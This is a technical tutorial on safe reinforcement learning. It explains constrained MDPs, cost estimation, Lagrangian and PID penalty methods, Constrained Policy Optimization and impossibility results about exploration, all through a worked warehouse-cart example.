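# Judging objectives and safety constraints from sampled trajectories, and the need to try unsafe actions

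## Policies, costs and trajectories

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After acting, the program receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that led to more reward. Researchers have used the method to play board games, steer robots, cool data centres and fine-tune language models.

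Safe reinforcement learning (RL) deals with tasks in which some attempts can do damage. Many methods estimate how good and how safe a way of acting is by running it and averaging the results. If the learner has no other way to know which actions do harm, it has to take some of them to find out. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem "a natural consequence of the trial-and-error nature of RL". We need to distinguish several terms that sound interchangeable in ordinary speech before we can say whether the harmful attempts are unavoidable and what could replace them.

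### A cart with three speeds

At each time step t the learner observes a state s_t, the situation it is in, and picks an action a_t. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action and not on the path that led there (the "Markov" in the names below refers to this property). A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. One recorded run of a policy is a trajectory:

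τ = (s_0, a_0, r_0, c_0, s_1, a_1, r_1, c_1, …)

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and c_t is the cost, a separate signal that records harm or danger. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 when something bad happens and 0 otherwise.

Chance enters through the policy and through the environment, so the same policy produces different trajectories on different runs. The usual way to judge it is by expected totals:

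J_r(π) = E_π[ r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T ]

J_c(π) = E_π[ c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T ]

E_π stands for the average over all trajectories that π could produce, weighted by how likely each one is, and T is the last step. J_r is the objective. (Many papers multiply the terms at step t by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor below 1, so that later steps count for less and endless runs still have finite totals.) A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is then the problem

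maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is a limit that a person chooses. A policy whose expected cost is within the limit is feasible. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on these processes is the standard reference, and Ray and colleagues describe the framework as the field's de facto standard.

For example, a warehouse cart might pick one speed for each trip. Each trip is a one-step trajectory from the same starting state, and the cost is 1 if the cart crashes. For simplicity, a crash doesn't change the reward.

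| Speed | Reward per trip | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.05 |
| Fast | 3 | 0.20 |

The owner sets d = 0.02, at most two expected crashes per hundred trips. If the cart goes medium with probability m and fast with probability f, and otherwise slow, then

J_r = 1 + m + 2f and J_c = 0.05m + 0.20f ≤ 0.02

Dividing the constraint by 0.05 gives m + 4f ≤ 0.4, so J_r is at most 1.4 − 2f. This bound falls as f increases, so the best feasible policy has f = 0 and m = 0.4. The cart then goes slow on 60% of trips and medium on 40%, for a reward of 1.4. Fast driving adds more reward per trip than medium, but it adds only 10 units per expected crash, compared with 20 for medium.

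The best policy here chooses its speed at random. Of the three fixed speeds, only slow is feasible, and it earns a reward of 1 while using none of the crash allowance. The mixture uses exactly all of it. More generally, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M constraints some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomness, so one constraint requires at most one extra speed. If only the long-run average matters, randomness is unnecessary. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that with a single constraint a fixed rotation does as well. Repeating three slow trips followed by two medium ones gives the same averages as the mixture, 1.4 for reward and 0.02 for crashes.

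Cost is kept separate from reward because subtracting a penalty for each crash gives a designer poor control over the level of safety. With a penalty of λ, the cart's score per trip is 1 for slow, 2 − 0.05λ for medium and 3 − 0.20λ for fast. The best policy is to always go fast when λ is below about 6.7, always go medium from there up to 20, and always go slow above 20. Slow and medium tie only at exactly 20, where every mixture of the two scores the same, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer 60/40. Ray and colleagues object more generally that a designer cannot check, before training, which penalty corresponds to the desired safety level. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, add that a large negative reward for dangerous states will generally steer an optimal policy away from them but leaves the size of the remaining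 risk unknown. Their example is a chemical plant that can explode, where folding the explosion into the plant's yield seems inappropriate to them.

### What the limit actually limits

The 60/40 policy is feasible even though it leads to crashes, because the constraint limits only the average harm. Over 1,000 trips, the cart makes about 400 at medium speed and crashes about 20 times. The chance of completing even 100 trips without a crash is 0.98^100, or about 13%.

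In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) think that a positive cost limit suits some costs but not others. A robot that must finish its job before its battery runs down has a soft constraint, so some cost is acceptable. For collisions with people, they want a limit of zero. They object that positive limits (typically 25 on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks) define the problem so that some failure is acceptable.

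*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to write a safety constraint. For most purposes, a coarser division into expected, probabilistic and state-wise limits is enough, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses much the same one.

The first is the CMDP's own limit on expected total cost, J_c(π) ≤ d. A probabilistic limit instead bounds the chance that any harm occurs during a run:

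P_π( c_t > 0 at some step t ) ≤ δ

The state-wise kind is a ban that holds at every step of every run, up to events of probability zero:

P_π( c_t = 0 at every step t ) = 1

On the cart, the first two coincide. A trip contains at most one crash, so the expected number of crashes per trip equals the probability of a crash. Geibel and Wysotzki prove this for any task in which a run ends at its first error. The total cost of a run is then either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability that it is 1.

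Limiting the expected total cost is different from limiting the probability of harm when harm can repeat within a run. Suppose the cart can scrape the shelves several times per trip. One policy has ten scrapes on one trip in a hundred and is otherwise clean. Another has a single scrape on ten trips in a hundred. Both have an expected total of 0.1 scrapes per trip, but the probability of a damaged trip is 0.01 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat the two formulations as not equivalent. However, if each harmful step has a cost of 1, without discounting, the probability of any harm can never exceed the expected number of harmful steps, as Wachi and colleagues note. An expected total of at most 0.02 then guarantees a probability of at most 0.02, so designers sometimes limit the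 expected total as a cautious substitute for limiting the probability, which is harder to work with directly.

The ban is much stricter. Medium and fast both crash sometimes, so it allows only "always slow", and the reward falls from 1.4 to 1. (Setting d = 0 in the CMDP has the same effect, since costs that are never negative can only average zero if they are always zero.) If slow driving carried a crash probability of even 0.001, the cart would have to stay parked. Geibel and Wysotzki hold that avoiding error states completely is in general impossible, and that the sensible aim is to keep the risk below a chosen threshold. The disagreement over bans seems to me to be more about applications than mathematics.

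The length of a run and what the cost signal records can both change the answer, even if the safety policy stays the same. A crash probability limit of 0.02 per trip allows an 87% chance of at least one crash in 100 trips, so a limit of 0.02 per hundred trips would be much stricter. The cost signal here records crashes. If a designer instead gave each speed a cost equal to its risk, and required the cost to stay at or below 0.05 at every step, trips at medium speed would always meet the requirement, but one in twenty would still involve a crash.

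### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

None of these formulas mentions learning. They describe one policy, whereas training produces a sequence of them, π_1, π_2, …, π_n, of which the last goes into use. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate methods whose final policy is safe from methods in which every intermediate policy is safe too. They draw the line for bans at every step, but it applies equally to a limit on the average:

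safe after training: J_c(π_n) ≤ d

safe during training: J_c(π_i) ≤ d for every i from 1 to n

Suppose the owner of the cart knows nothing about the crash probabilities and runs 100 trips at each speed to measure them. The expected number of crashes is 0 + 5 + 20 = 25 in 300 trips, more than four times the 6 that the limit allows. The owner may well then settle on a policy close to the ideal 60/40 mixture, and that policy could pass a safety check even though the trips used to find it exceeded the limit. Exceeding the limit while the policy is still being learned is called a training-time violation. Safe exploration means gathering the information needed to learn while keeping within the constraint throughout.

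Papers on safe reinforcement learning differ in whether they offer safety during training or safety of the trained policy. Wagner and colleagues say they care about the deployed policy, and assume that training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting that contains the violations. According to Wachi and colleagues, methods built on cumulative costs usually aim for safety once learning has converged, while methods that guarantee safety during training typically start from limits at each step. *ProSh* (2025) notes that the common multiplier methods, which turn the constraint into a penalty and adjust its weight during training, have no formal safety guarantee either during training or afterward.

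Mestres and colleagues prove an intermediate theorem. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability every later one violates the constraint by at most a small margin. This margin shrinks as the learner collects more trajectories per update and as its estimates become less biased. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation decays towards that margin. The researchers acknowledge that their robot experiments do not meet all the theorem's assumptions.

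How hard it is to stay safe during training depends heavily on what the learner can know before it acts. In model-free learning, it has only trajectories and no description of how the environment responds. Mestres and colleagues work in this setting, where the transition probabilities are unknown, so the learner cannot calculate J_r or J_c exactly and estimates both from runs of the policy. In model-based learning, the learner has a dynamics model, a given or learned function that predicts the next state from the present state and action. With the cart's weight, its braking distance and a floor plan, an engineer might calculate that the fast speed overshoots a certain corner, and never try it. A model-free learner would have to estimate that risk from the crashes it records. However, a learned model also needs trajectories to learn from, and predicting where the cart ends up does not by itself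 determine which places count as a crash.

### Unsafe, infeasible and unknown

An action is unsafe if it causes or may cause cost in the state where the learner takes it. For the cart, medium and fast are unsafe, but slow is not. Feasibility is a property of a whole policy. "Always medium" is infeasible because its expected cost is 0.05 and the limit is 0.02. The 60/40 policy is feasible even though 40% of its actions are unsafe.

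So under a limit on the average, safe exploration can include unsafe actions. If the owner knows that slow driving never crashes, the cart can try any other speed on a randomly chosen 2% of its trips and stay within the limit, because even a speed that crashed every time would add only 0.02 to the average. The constraint holds from the first day, even though the cart may crash. A ban on unsafe actions at every step would not allow this.

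An action not yet known to be safe may or may not be unsafe, because the description refers only to the learner's information. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes this distinction for states. Its "known" states are those close to cases the learner has already stored as safe. The unknown region contains all the error states, but also some harmless ones. Similarly, the cart's slow speed has a crash probability of 0, but the owner has no evidence of that before the first trip. A rule that forbade every action not known to be safe would prevent all crashes, but the cart could never leave the loading bay.

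## How learning algorithms estimate reward and cost from samples

Once the cart leaves the loading bay, its owner can judge a policy by counting. Let R(τ_i) and C(τ_i) be the total reward and total cost of the i-th recorded trip. After N trips with the same policy, the estimates are

Ĵ_r = (1/N) Σ_i R(τ_i)

Ĵ_c = (1/N) Σ_i C(τ_i)

Statisticians call these Monte Carlo estimates. They are correct on average over many batches of trips, but the estimate from a single batch can be far off, especially when the harm is rare.

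### How many crashes a measurement takes

If each trip crashes with probability p, the standard error of Ĵ_c (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is √(p(1 − p)/N). For the 60/40 policy p is 0.02, so the estimate from a batch of 60 trips has a standard error of 0.018, almost as large as the crash rate itself. About 30% of such batches contain no crash, so their estimated cost is zero. The reward is 1.4, and its estimate from the same 60 trips has a standard error of only 0.06, because every trip earns something.

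The standard error, as a fraction of the crash rate p, is √((1 − p)/(pN)), where N is the number of trips and pN is the expected number of crashes. Measuring a crash rate to within 10% therefore takes about 100 crashes, however rare crashes are. A safer policy needs more trips to produce that many crashes, about 100,000 at p = 0.001 compared with 4,900 at p = 0.02.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, derive the same 1/(pN) scaling, under some regularity assumptions, for the squared relative error of an estimated violation probability and of its gradient. To avoid this scaling, they limit a cautious bound computed from the mean and variance of the total cost, so that runs with small costs also provide information. This works when most runs have some cost, so it would not help with the cart, whose only cost is a crash.

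### Why an untried speed adds nothing

To improve a policy, the learner also has to know how J_r and J_c change when the policy changes. Suppose the policy π_θ depends on a list of adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. If P_θ(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ, then

J_c(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) C(τ)

Since the gradient of P_θ equals P_θ times the gradient of log P_θ,

∇J_c(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) C(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ)

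The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. This leaves

∇J_c(θ) = E[ C(τ) Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) ]

The sum over t is the score of the trajectory. Replacing C with R gives the gradient for reward. The learner estimates both gradients by averaging over its batch, using only the recorded actions, rewards and costs.

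On the cart, let θ hold one number per speed, with π(a) proportional to e^θ_a. The estimated effect of θ_fast on crashes is then

(1/N) Σ_i c_i (1[a_i = fast] − π(fast))

where the bracket 1[…] is 1 if trip i was fast and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy goes slow on 59% of trips, medium on 40% and fast on 1%. The true gradient is 0.01 × (0.20 − 0.022) = 0.0018, so raising θ_fast causes more crashes. But 55% of 60-trip batches contain no fast trip. If such a batch has one crash at medium speed, the estimate is −0.01/60, or about −0.0002, which has the wrong sign. An update that tried to reduce crashes would make fast driving slightly more likely, simply because a crash at medium speed counts against medium and in favour of every other speed.

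θ_fast still moves in that batch, because the three probabilities have to add up to 1. However, nothing in the estimate depends on how dangerous fast driving is, and the result would be the same if fast driving crashed every time. The estimator is right on average only because about 11% of batches contain a fast crash, and a single one contributes 0.0165, roughly nine times the true gradient.

A neural network shares its weights across states, so a crash at one corner can make fast driving less likely at another. This generalises from the trips the cart made, and it may be wrong. The formula also applies only to trajectories from the current policy, so the simplest methods discard each batch after one update. Learners that reuse old data can correct for the difference between policies with importance weights. According to Ray and colleagues, model-free methods that keep no store of past experience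 have a basic limit, because they must keep having accidents to learn from them.

### Value functions for reward and cost

The score formula multiplies every action in a trajectory by the trajectory's whole cost, including costs from before the action. Most algorithms reduce the resulting noise with learned value functions. For cost, these are

V_c(s) = expected total cost from state s onwards

Q_c(s,a) = the same, if the next action is a

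A_c(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) − V_c(s)

The cost advantage A_c(s_t,a_t) is how much more cost to expect from taking action a_t in state s_t than from the policy's usual behaviour in that state, so a positive value is bad. Replacing C(τ) with A_c(s_t,a_t) inside the sum leaves the true gradient unchanged. The estimate then no longer penalises a cart's careful driving for the risk that comes from being in a crowded aisle.

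The learner usually trains one network to predict V_c from the costs that followed each recorded state, and another to predict V_r from the rewards. It can instead use c_t + V_c(s_{t+1}) as the training target for V_c, which is less noisy but includes any error in the prediction for the next state.

On the cart, subtracting V_c = 0.022 from each trip's cost removes most of the false signal about fast driving. In the batch with no fast trips and one crash, the estimate becomes +0.00005. With two crashes it would be −0.0001. Both are close to zero, but the sign now depends on how many medium-speed trips happen to crash, and the batch still contains no information about fast driving. A cost network can only extrapolate the cost of an action the policy has never tried. If the policy then favours actions whose predicted cost is too low, these errors don't average out.

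Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, keep the reward and cost networks separate. Earlier methods trained one network on reward and penalty combined, so its predictions became outdated whenever the penalty weight λ changed. With separate networks, the learner can compute the combined advantage, A_r − λA_c, for any λ.

### A penalty that adds up past excess

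The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty λ during training, so the owner doesn't have to guess it beforehand. It starts from the function

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

and looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible while λ, which cannot be negative, makes it as small as possible. When the cost is above the limit, raising λ lowers L. When the cost is below it, lowering λ does. After each batch the learner takes a step in that direction:

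λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d))

Here η is the step size, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation". The learner then moves θ along the estimated gradient of J_r − λJ_c, refits the value networks and collects the next batch. Stooke and colleagues also divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ, so that a large penalty doesn't make the step too large.

This price depends on the whole history of training. If λ never hits zero along the way, repeating the update gives

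λ_k = λ_0 + η × (sum of all past values of Ĵ_c − d)

Suppose the cart starts from λ = 0 with η = 10 and batches of 60 trips. The limit allows 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 crashes per batch, and each crash beyond that raises λ by 10/60, or one sixth. Slow and medium tie at λ = 20, so reaching the tie takes 20 × 6 = 120 crashes above the allowance.

The table shows the expected course of training if the cart always switches immediately to the best policy for the current λ, which is fast up to about 6.7 and then medium up to 20.

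| Policy | λ | Batches | Crashes | Allowed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 to 7.2 | 4 | 48 | 4.8 | 43.2 |
| Always medium | 7.2 to 20.1 | 43 | 129 | 51.6 | 77.4 |
| Total | | 47 | 177 | 56.4 | 120.6 |

Most of the excess comes from medium speed, which violates the limit only slightly. λ rises more slowly when the violation is smaller, so smaller violations last longer.

When λ passes 20, the cart switches to always slow. Each crash-free batch then lowers λ by 0.2 until medium speed becomes worthwhile again, and each batch at medium speed raises it by 0.3. In the long run the cart spends two batches in five at medium speed, so its average behaviour matches the ideal 60/40 policy, but no policy in the sequence is that mixture. If training stops during a medium phase, the owner deploys a policy with a crash rate of 0.05.

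Real learners change their policies gradually, which adds a delay. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The high penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, λ slowly falls, and the cost climbs again. Stooke and colleagues saw overshoot or slowly fading swings like these in most of the tasks in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues' set of simulated robot tasks. They also point out that convergence proofs for the method have relied on λ changing more slowly than the policy, so the learner could go through many policies that violate the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

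### Raising the penalty sooner

On the cart, the number of excess crashes before λ reaches its final value λ* is

(λ* − λ_0) × N/η

The two obvious remedies are a higher starting value λ_0 and a larger step size η.

Setting λ_0 to exactly 20 would avoid all 120. However, 20 is the extra reward from medium speed divided by its crash probability (1/0.05), and the owner doesn't know that probability yet. Starting far too high is safe but slow. From λ_0 = 1,000, the cart would need 4,900 crash-free batches, or 294,000 slow trips, before medium speed became worth trying.

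In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried starting the multiplier λ at 1,000 on simple simulated robots. This kept the robots within the limit but could substantially reduce their reward. The researchers doubt that a high starting value is enough in general, because a robot may learn a dangerous skill after λ has fallen. In one of their Lagrangian runs, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and λ could not rise fast enough to compensate.

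A larger η proportionally reduces the number of excess crashes the cart would need, to 12 with η = 100. But it also increases the effect of chance on λ by the same factor. Under the 60/40 policy, sampling error alone moves λ by about 0.18 per batch when η is 10, by 1.8 when η is 100 and by 18 when η is 1,000. With η = 1,000, one ordinary batch could take λ from 20 to nearly zero or nearly 40. Stooke and colleagues found a similar tradeoff in a simulated four-legged robot. A large step size removed the oscillations in cost, but the penalty jumped between extremes and the final reward was lower.

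The right η also depends on the units of reward. If a slow trip earned 100 instead of 1, with the other rewards scaled to match, λ* would be 2,000, and η = 10 would require 12,000 excess crashes. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Training then went almost the same way when they multiplied the rewards by 10 or by 0.1.

A ceiling on the multiplier λ makes large steps less risky. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the step size equal to the ceiling for a model that adapts during use without changing its weights. The average λ peaked at between a quarter and just under half of the ceiling, and on most tasks it did so within the first three episodes. However, choosing the ceiling requires earlier runs, in which the method tests eight fixed penalties on training tasks and picks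 the largest value up to which the reward stays above 75% of its unpenalised level.

### Smoothing the penalty

Engineers know the Lagrangian update as integral control, because it acts on accumulated error. Thermostats and cruise controls often add two further terms, and Stooke and colleagues do the same for λ:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Δ is the latest excess, Ĵ_c − d. I is the running total of Δ, kept at or above zero. ∂ is the increase in cost since the previous batch, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term K_P Δ raises the penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and removes that increase when the excess disappears. The derivative term K_D ∂ can raise the penalty while the cost is rising but still below the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the original method, with K_I in the role of η.

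This combination, called PID control, can prevent much of the overshoot, but it doesn't remove the 120 crashes. At the ideal 60/40 policy, the excess is zero and the cost is steady, so apart from noise the proportional and derivative terms are zero, and the integral term has to supply the whole penalty of 20. With K_I = 10, I must reach 2, which in batches of 60 again takes 120 crashes above the allowance. PID control reduces the extra violations from later swings. It also keeps rewards high over a wide range of K_I, so the designer can use a larger K_I. In the four environments where Stooke and colleagues compared control with and without the proportional term, adding it reduced total excess cost for every K_I below about 0.1.

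PID control adds two settings to tune and is more sensitive to noise. Two batches from an unchanged 60/40 policy typically differ by about 0.026 in estimated cost, which is more than the limit, and the derivative term adds to λ after any rise, so Stooke and colleagues smooth its input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID settings rarely carry over from one task to another. Their controller continuously estimates the combined effect of noise and policy changes on the cost, then adjusts λ to cancel it. In one set of runs on a simulated car-pushing task, the policy violated the limit during 55% of training with the original update, 45% with PID and 29% with their controller.

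The running total grows quickly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces it with a weighted average in which old excess fades. But the average also fades once the crash rate falls to the limit, so λ can stay at 20 only if some excess persists. If K_P and K_I add up to 1,000, for example, the steady excess is 20/1,000 = 0.02, which gives a crash rate of 0.04, twice the limit.

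Another option is to change the limit during training, though researchers disagree about whether to tighten or relax it. Zhang and colleagues start with a target equal to the current cost and lower it smoothly to d, because demanding full compliance at once causes overshoot. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, start with a limit stricter than d and relax it, because they observed smaller bursts of cost under strict limits. For the cart, the strict start works better. With an initial limit of zero and η = 10, λ reaches 20 after 28 batches and 120 crashes, about 86 more than the true limit allows. But the cart can easily obey a limit of zero, and Sootla and colleagues have to assume that the task remains solvable at every limit on their schedule.

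If the constraint applies to each state separately, one λ is not enough, so some methods train a network to output a multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes the oscillations worse, partly because a penalty learned at a hazard spreads to harmless states nearby.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

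Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, calculates a new multiplier from the latest estimates at each update instead of keeping the running total. In the same update, it looks for a nearby policy that already meets the constraint.

The difficulty is that the learner has trajectories only from the current policy π_k, while the constraint concerns the next one. For a candidate policy π and a discount factor γ, an exact identity connects the two:

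J_c(π) = J_c(π_k) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[ A_c(s,a) ], with s from π and a from π

A_c is the cost advantage under π_k. The learner can't evaluate the right-hand side, because it doesn't know which states π would visit. CPO replaces them with the states that π_k did visit:

L_c(π) = J_c(π_k) + (1/(1 − γ)) E[ A_c(s,a) ], with s from π_k and a from π

L_c and L_r are surrogates for J_c and J_r. Each has the same value and gradient as the original at π_k, but becomes less accurate as π moves away from π_k. If the new policy often sends the cart down an aisle that the old one rarely used, L_c gives that aisle too little weight.

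So CPO allows only small changes. It measures the distance between two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of their action probabilities, averaged over the visited states, and solves

maximise L_r(π) subject to L_c(π) ≤ d and KL(π, π_k) ≤ κ

The policies within distance κ form the trust region. Achiam and colleagues prove that a solution of this problem satisfies

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2κ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)²

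where ε_c is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The last term bounds how far a single update can exceed the limit. It can be very large. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it equals 1,400 × ε_c, so even an ε_c of 0.1 permits a violation of 140. Tangri and Calliess, who extend CPO to limits on the probability of high cost, note that their bound has the same weakness as γ approaches 1, unless the trust region shrinks too.

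For networks with thousands of parameters, CPO solves the problem approximately by treating the surrogates as linear in θ and the distance as quadratic. It then shortens the proposed step until the sample estimates satisfy the constraints. If no policy in the trust region appears to meet the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces estimated cost as far as the trust region allows. In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin by increasing the cost by the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

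The bound assumes exact expected costs and advantages and an exact solution to the update, so it doesn't cover sampling error or recovery steps. For the cart, only sampling error matters, because every trip starts from the same state and lasts one step, which makes L_c equal to J_c and the approximation error zero. Suppose the cart starts at 98% slow, 1% medium and 1% fast, for an expected cost of 0.0025. About 86% of its 60-trip batches contain no crash, and a learner relying on one of those would estimate every speed's crash probability as zero. The constraint would then rule nothing out, and any fast trips in the batch would push the update towards more fast driving. With κ = 0.01, the trust region limits the share of fast trips to at most about 2.7% after one update, which keeps the expected cost near 0.006.

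The trust region also keeps the learner close to actions it has already tried. If π_k gives an action zero probability, the KL divergence to any policy that uses it is infinite, so a cart that starts with 100% slow trips would never leave that policy. To improve, it has to begin with some chance of medium speed, and some of those trips will crash.

In principle, though, CPO could observe the crashes it needs without exceeding the permitted crash rate. Measuring medium speed's crash probability to within 10% takes about 95 crashes, which would take 4,750 trips at the permitted rate of 0.02 crashes per trip. The guarantee has been hard to achieve in practice. Achiam and colleagues found that CPO kept closer to the limit than a Lagrangian method, but Ray and colleagues found the reverse on Safety Gym, where approximation errors left CPO above the limit in nearly every environment. Ray and colleagues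 left out the safety margin based on predicted danger, which may explain part of the difference.

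## The argument that unsafe actions must be tried

The methods described so far all need crashes to find out how dangerous a speed is. Whether any algorithm could do without them depends on what the learner has to go on. The argument that none could rests on six premises:

1. Feasibility is a fact about what happens when the policy acts.
2. The learner does not know the dynamics or the costs beforehand.
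3. The results of tried actions carry no information about untried ones.
4. Nobody else supplies the missing information.
5. Every trial has real effects.
6. The learner will not simply give up untested actions.

Whether a policy is feasible depends on what happens when it runs, because J_c is defined as an average over the trajectories the policy produces. The policy "always go fast" may be feasible on dry concrete but infeasible on a wet floor, so nobody can determine its feasibility by inspecting the policy alone.

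The other premises describe the learner's circumstances, and they hold to different degrees. Model-free learning usually assumes that the dynamics and costs are unknown, although most owners know something about them, such as that a cart can't drive through a shelf. The claim that tried actions carry no information about untried ones is the strongest of the six. It holds exactly for a learner that keeps a separate crash estimate for each speed, but neural networks extrapolate from one action to another, correctly or not. Trials have real effects in a warehouse but not in a simulation such as Safety Gym. The premise that the learner won't give up untested actions follows from the objective, since the best feasible policy may use one of them.

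### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose the cart has only two speeds and the owner bans all unsafe actions. The slow speed earns 1 per trip, and the owner knows the cart never crashes at that speed. The fast speed earns 3 per trip. At the fast speed, the cart never crashes in the harmless world but crashes on 20% of trips in the harmful world. The two worlds are otherwise identical.

Now run the same learning algorithm in both worlds, with the same random numbers. Until the first fast trip the cart makes only slow trips, which go the same way in both. The algorithm therefore receives the same data and makes the same choices, so it either makes its first fast trip at the same point in both worlds or never makes one in either. Let p be the probability that it goes fast at least once in T trips. This probability is the same in both worlds, and so

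harmful world: probability of an unsafe action = p

harmless world: expected reward forgone ≥ 2T(1 − p)

The second line holds because a cart that never goes fast earns T instead of 3T. No value of p makes both lines zero. If the owner requires the probability of any unsafe action to be at most δ in either world, then p ≤ δ and the cart forgoes at least 2T(1 − δ) in the harmless world. With δ = 0.01 and 1,000 trips, it forgoes at least 1,980 out of a possible 3,000. A better algorithm can't avoid this loss, because the difference between the two worlds is not in its data.

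The proof uses each premise. If the policy alone determined the danger, "always fast" would be equally dangerous in both worlds. With a floor plan, a supervisor or a revealing skid on a slow trip, the algorithm could behave differently in the two worlds before its first fast trip. If that trip took place in a simulator, p could be 1 without putting anyone at risk. An owner who is content with slow driving can set p to 0.

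The argument shows only that the learner must either risk harm in one world or forgo reward in the other, which is weaker than the claim that learners must take unsafe actions. A cart that always goes slow never takes an unsafe action, and in the harmful world it loses nothing by going slow, though it can't learn that it is in that world.

The proof also does not establish whether the learner has to break its constraint. If a limit of d = 0.02 replaced the ban, the learner would eventually find out which world the cart was in from the 2% of trial trips described earlier. In the harmful world, those trips would cause a few crashes, which the limit would permit.

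*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) proves a version of this result for bandits, which are tasks where every round is a fresh choice among the same actions. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar inputs have similar rewards, differing by at most L per unit of distance between the inputs. The existing policy is known to work well at one familiar input.

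In the difficult case, every input lies at distance T from the familiar one, where T is also the number of rounds. Committing earns 1 each time in the good world and 1 − LT in the bad world. The agent's regret is the reward it misses compared with the best choices. Committing once in the bad world adds LT − 1 to the regret, while never committing in the good world gives a regret of T. If a fair coin decides between the worlds, the expected regret is at least the smaller of T/2 and (LT − 1)/2. This bound grows linearly with T, so the average regret per round does not approach zero.

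In this construction, one mistake can cause as much loss as a lifetime of missed opportunities. A cart crash, by contrast, causes a fixed loss, so over a long enough run the cart can test fast driving and still make up for it. According to Liaw and Plaut, nearly all theory of sequential decision-making assumes that errors are recoverable in this way. Without that assumption, trying everything once can be disastrous. They show that if the average distance from the familiar input is infinite, one commit made without looking at the input can have infinite expected regret.

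### Safe actions that reveal nothing

The owner in the two-worlds proof knew that slow driving was safe. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study how much this kind of knowledge helps. In each of T rounds, their learner chooses an action a that must satisfy f*(a) ≤ 0. It knows only a class of functions that contains f*. After each round, it receives a noisy measurement of f* for the action it took, but it learns how much reward every action would have earned.

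Learning without violations is impossible in this setting unless the learner starts with a safe set. If no action is safe under every function in the class, the learner's first action violates the constraint under at least one of them.

An initial safe set may still not be enough. In one of Sridharan and Yoo's examples, the actions are vectors and the constraint is f·a ≤ 0, for an unknown vector f of length at most 1. The learner knows only that the zero vector is safe. But f·0 equals 0 for every f, so the learner measures only noise when it takes that action. It can never rule out any possible f, and has to repeat the zero action forever. Similarly, keeping the cart parked is safe but teaches the learner nothing about any speed. If the opposite of every action is also available, at least one of each pair a and −a must be safe, but the learner has no safe way to find out which.

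The general result concerns a set P* of actions with three properties:

- Every action in P* is safe.
- Even exact knowledge of f* on all of P* would leave every action outside it possibly unsafe.
- The best action in P* is worse than the best safe action overall by at least c*, per round.

A learner that must satisfy the constraint in every round, with high probability, can never leave P*. It therefore loses at least c* each time, and

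regret ≥ c*T

In the harmless world of the two-speed cart, P* contains only slow driving and c* is 2, which gives the 2T found above.

Sridharan and Yoo also work out when such a trap exists. For each round, they take the extra loss from using only provably safe actions and subtract a constant κ times the remaining uncertainty about the constraint at the chosen action. If for some κ this difference stays positive on average, however the learner chooses among its provably safe actions, a trap exists and no learner that is safe in every round can have regret that grows more slowly than T. Such a learner keeps incurring extra loss while learning too little about the constraint. The theorem is asymptotic and assumes fixed losses and a class of constraints that is not too complex.

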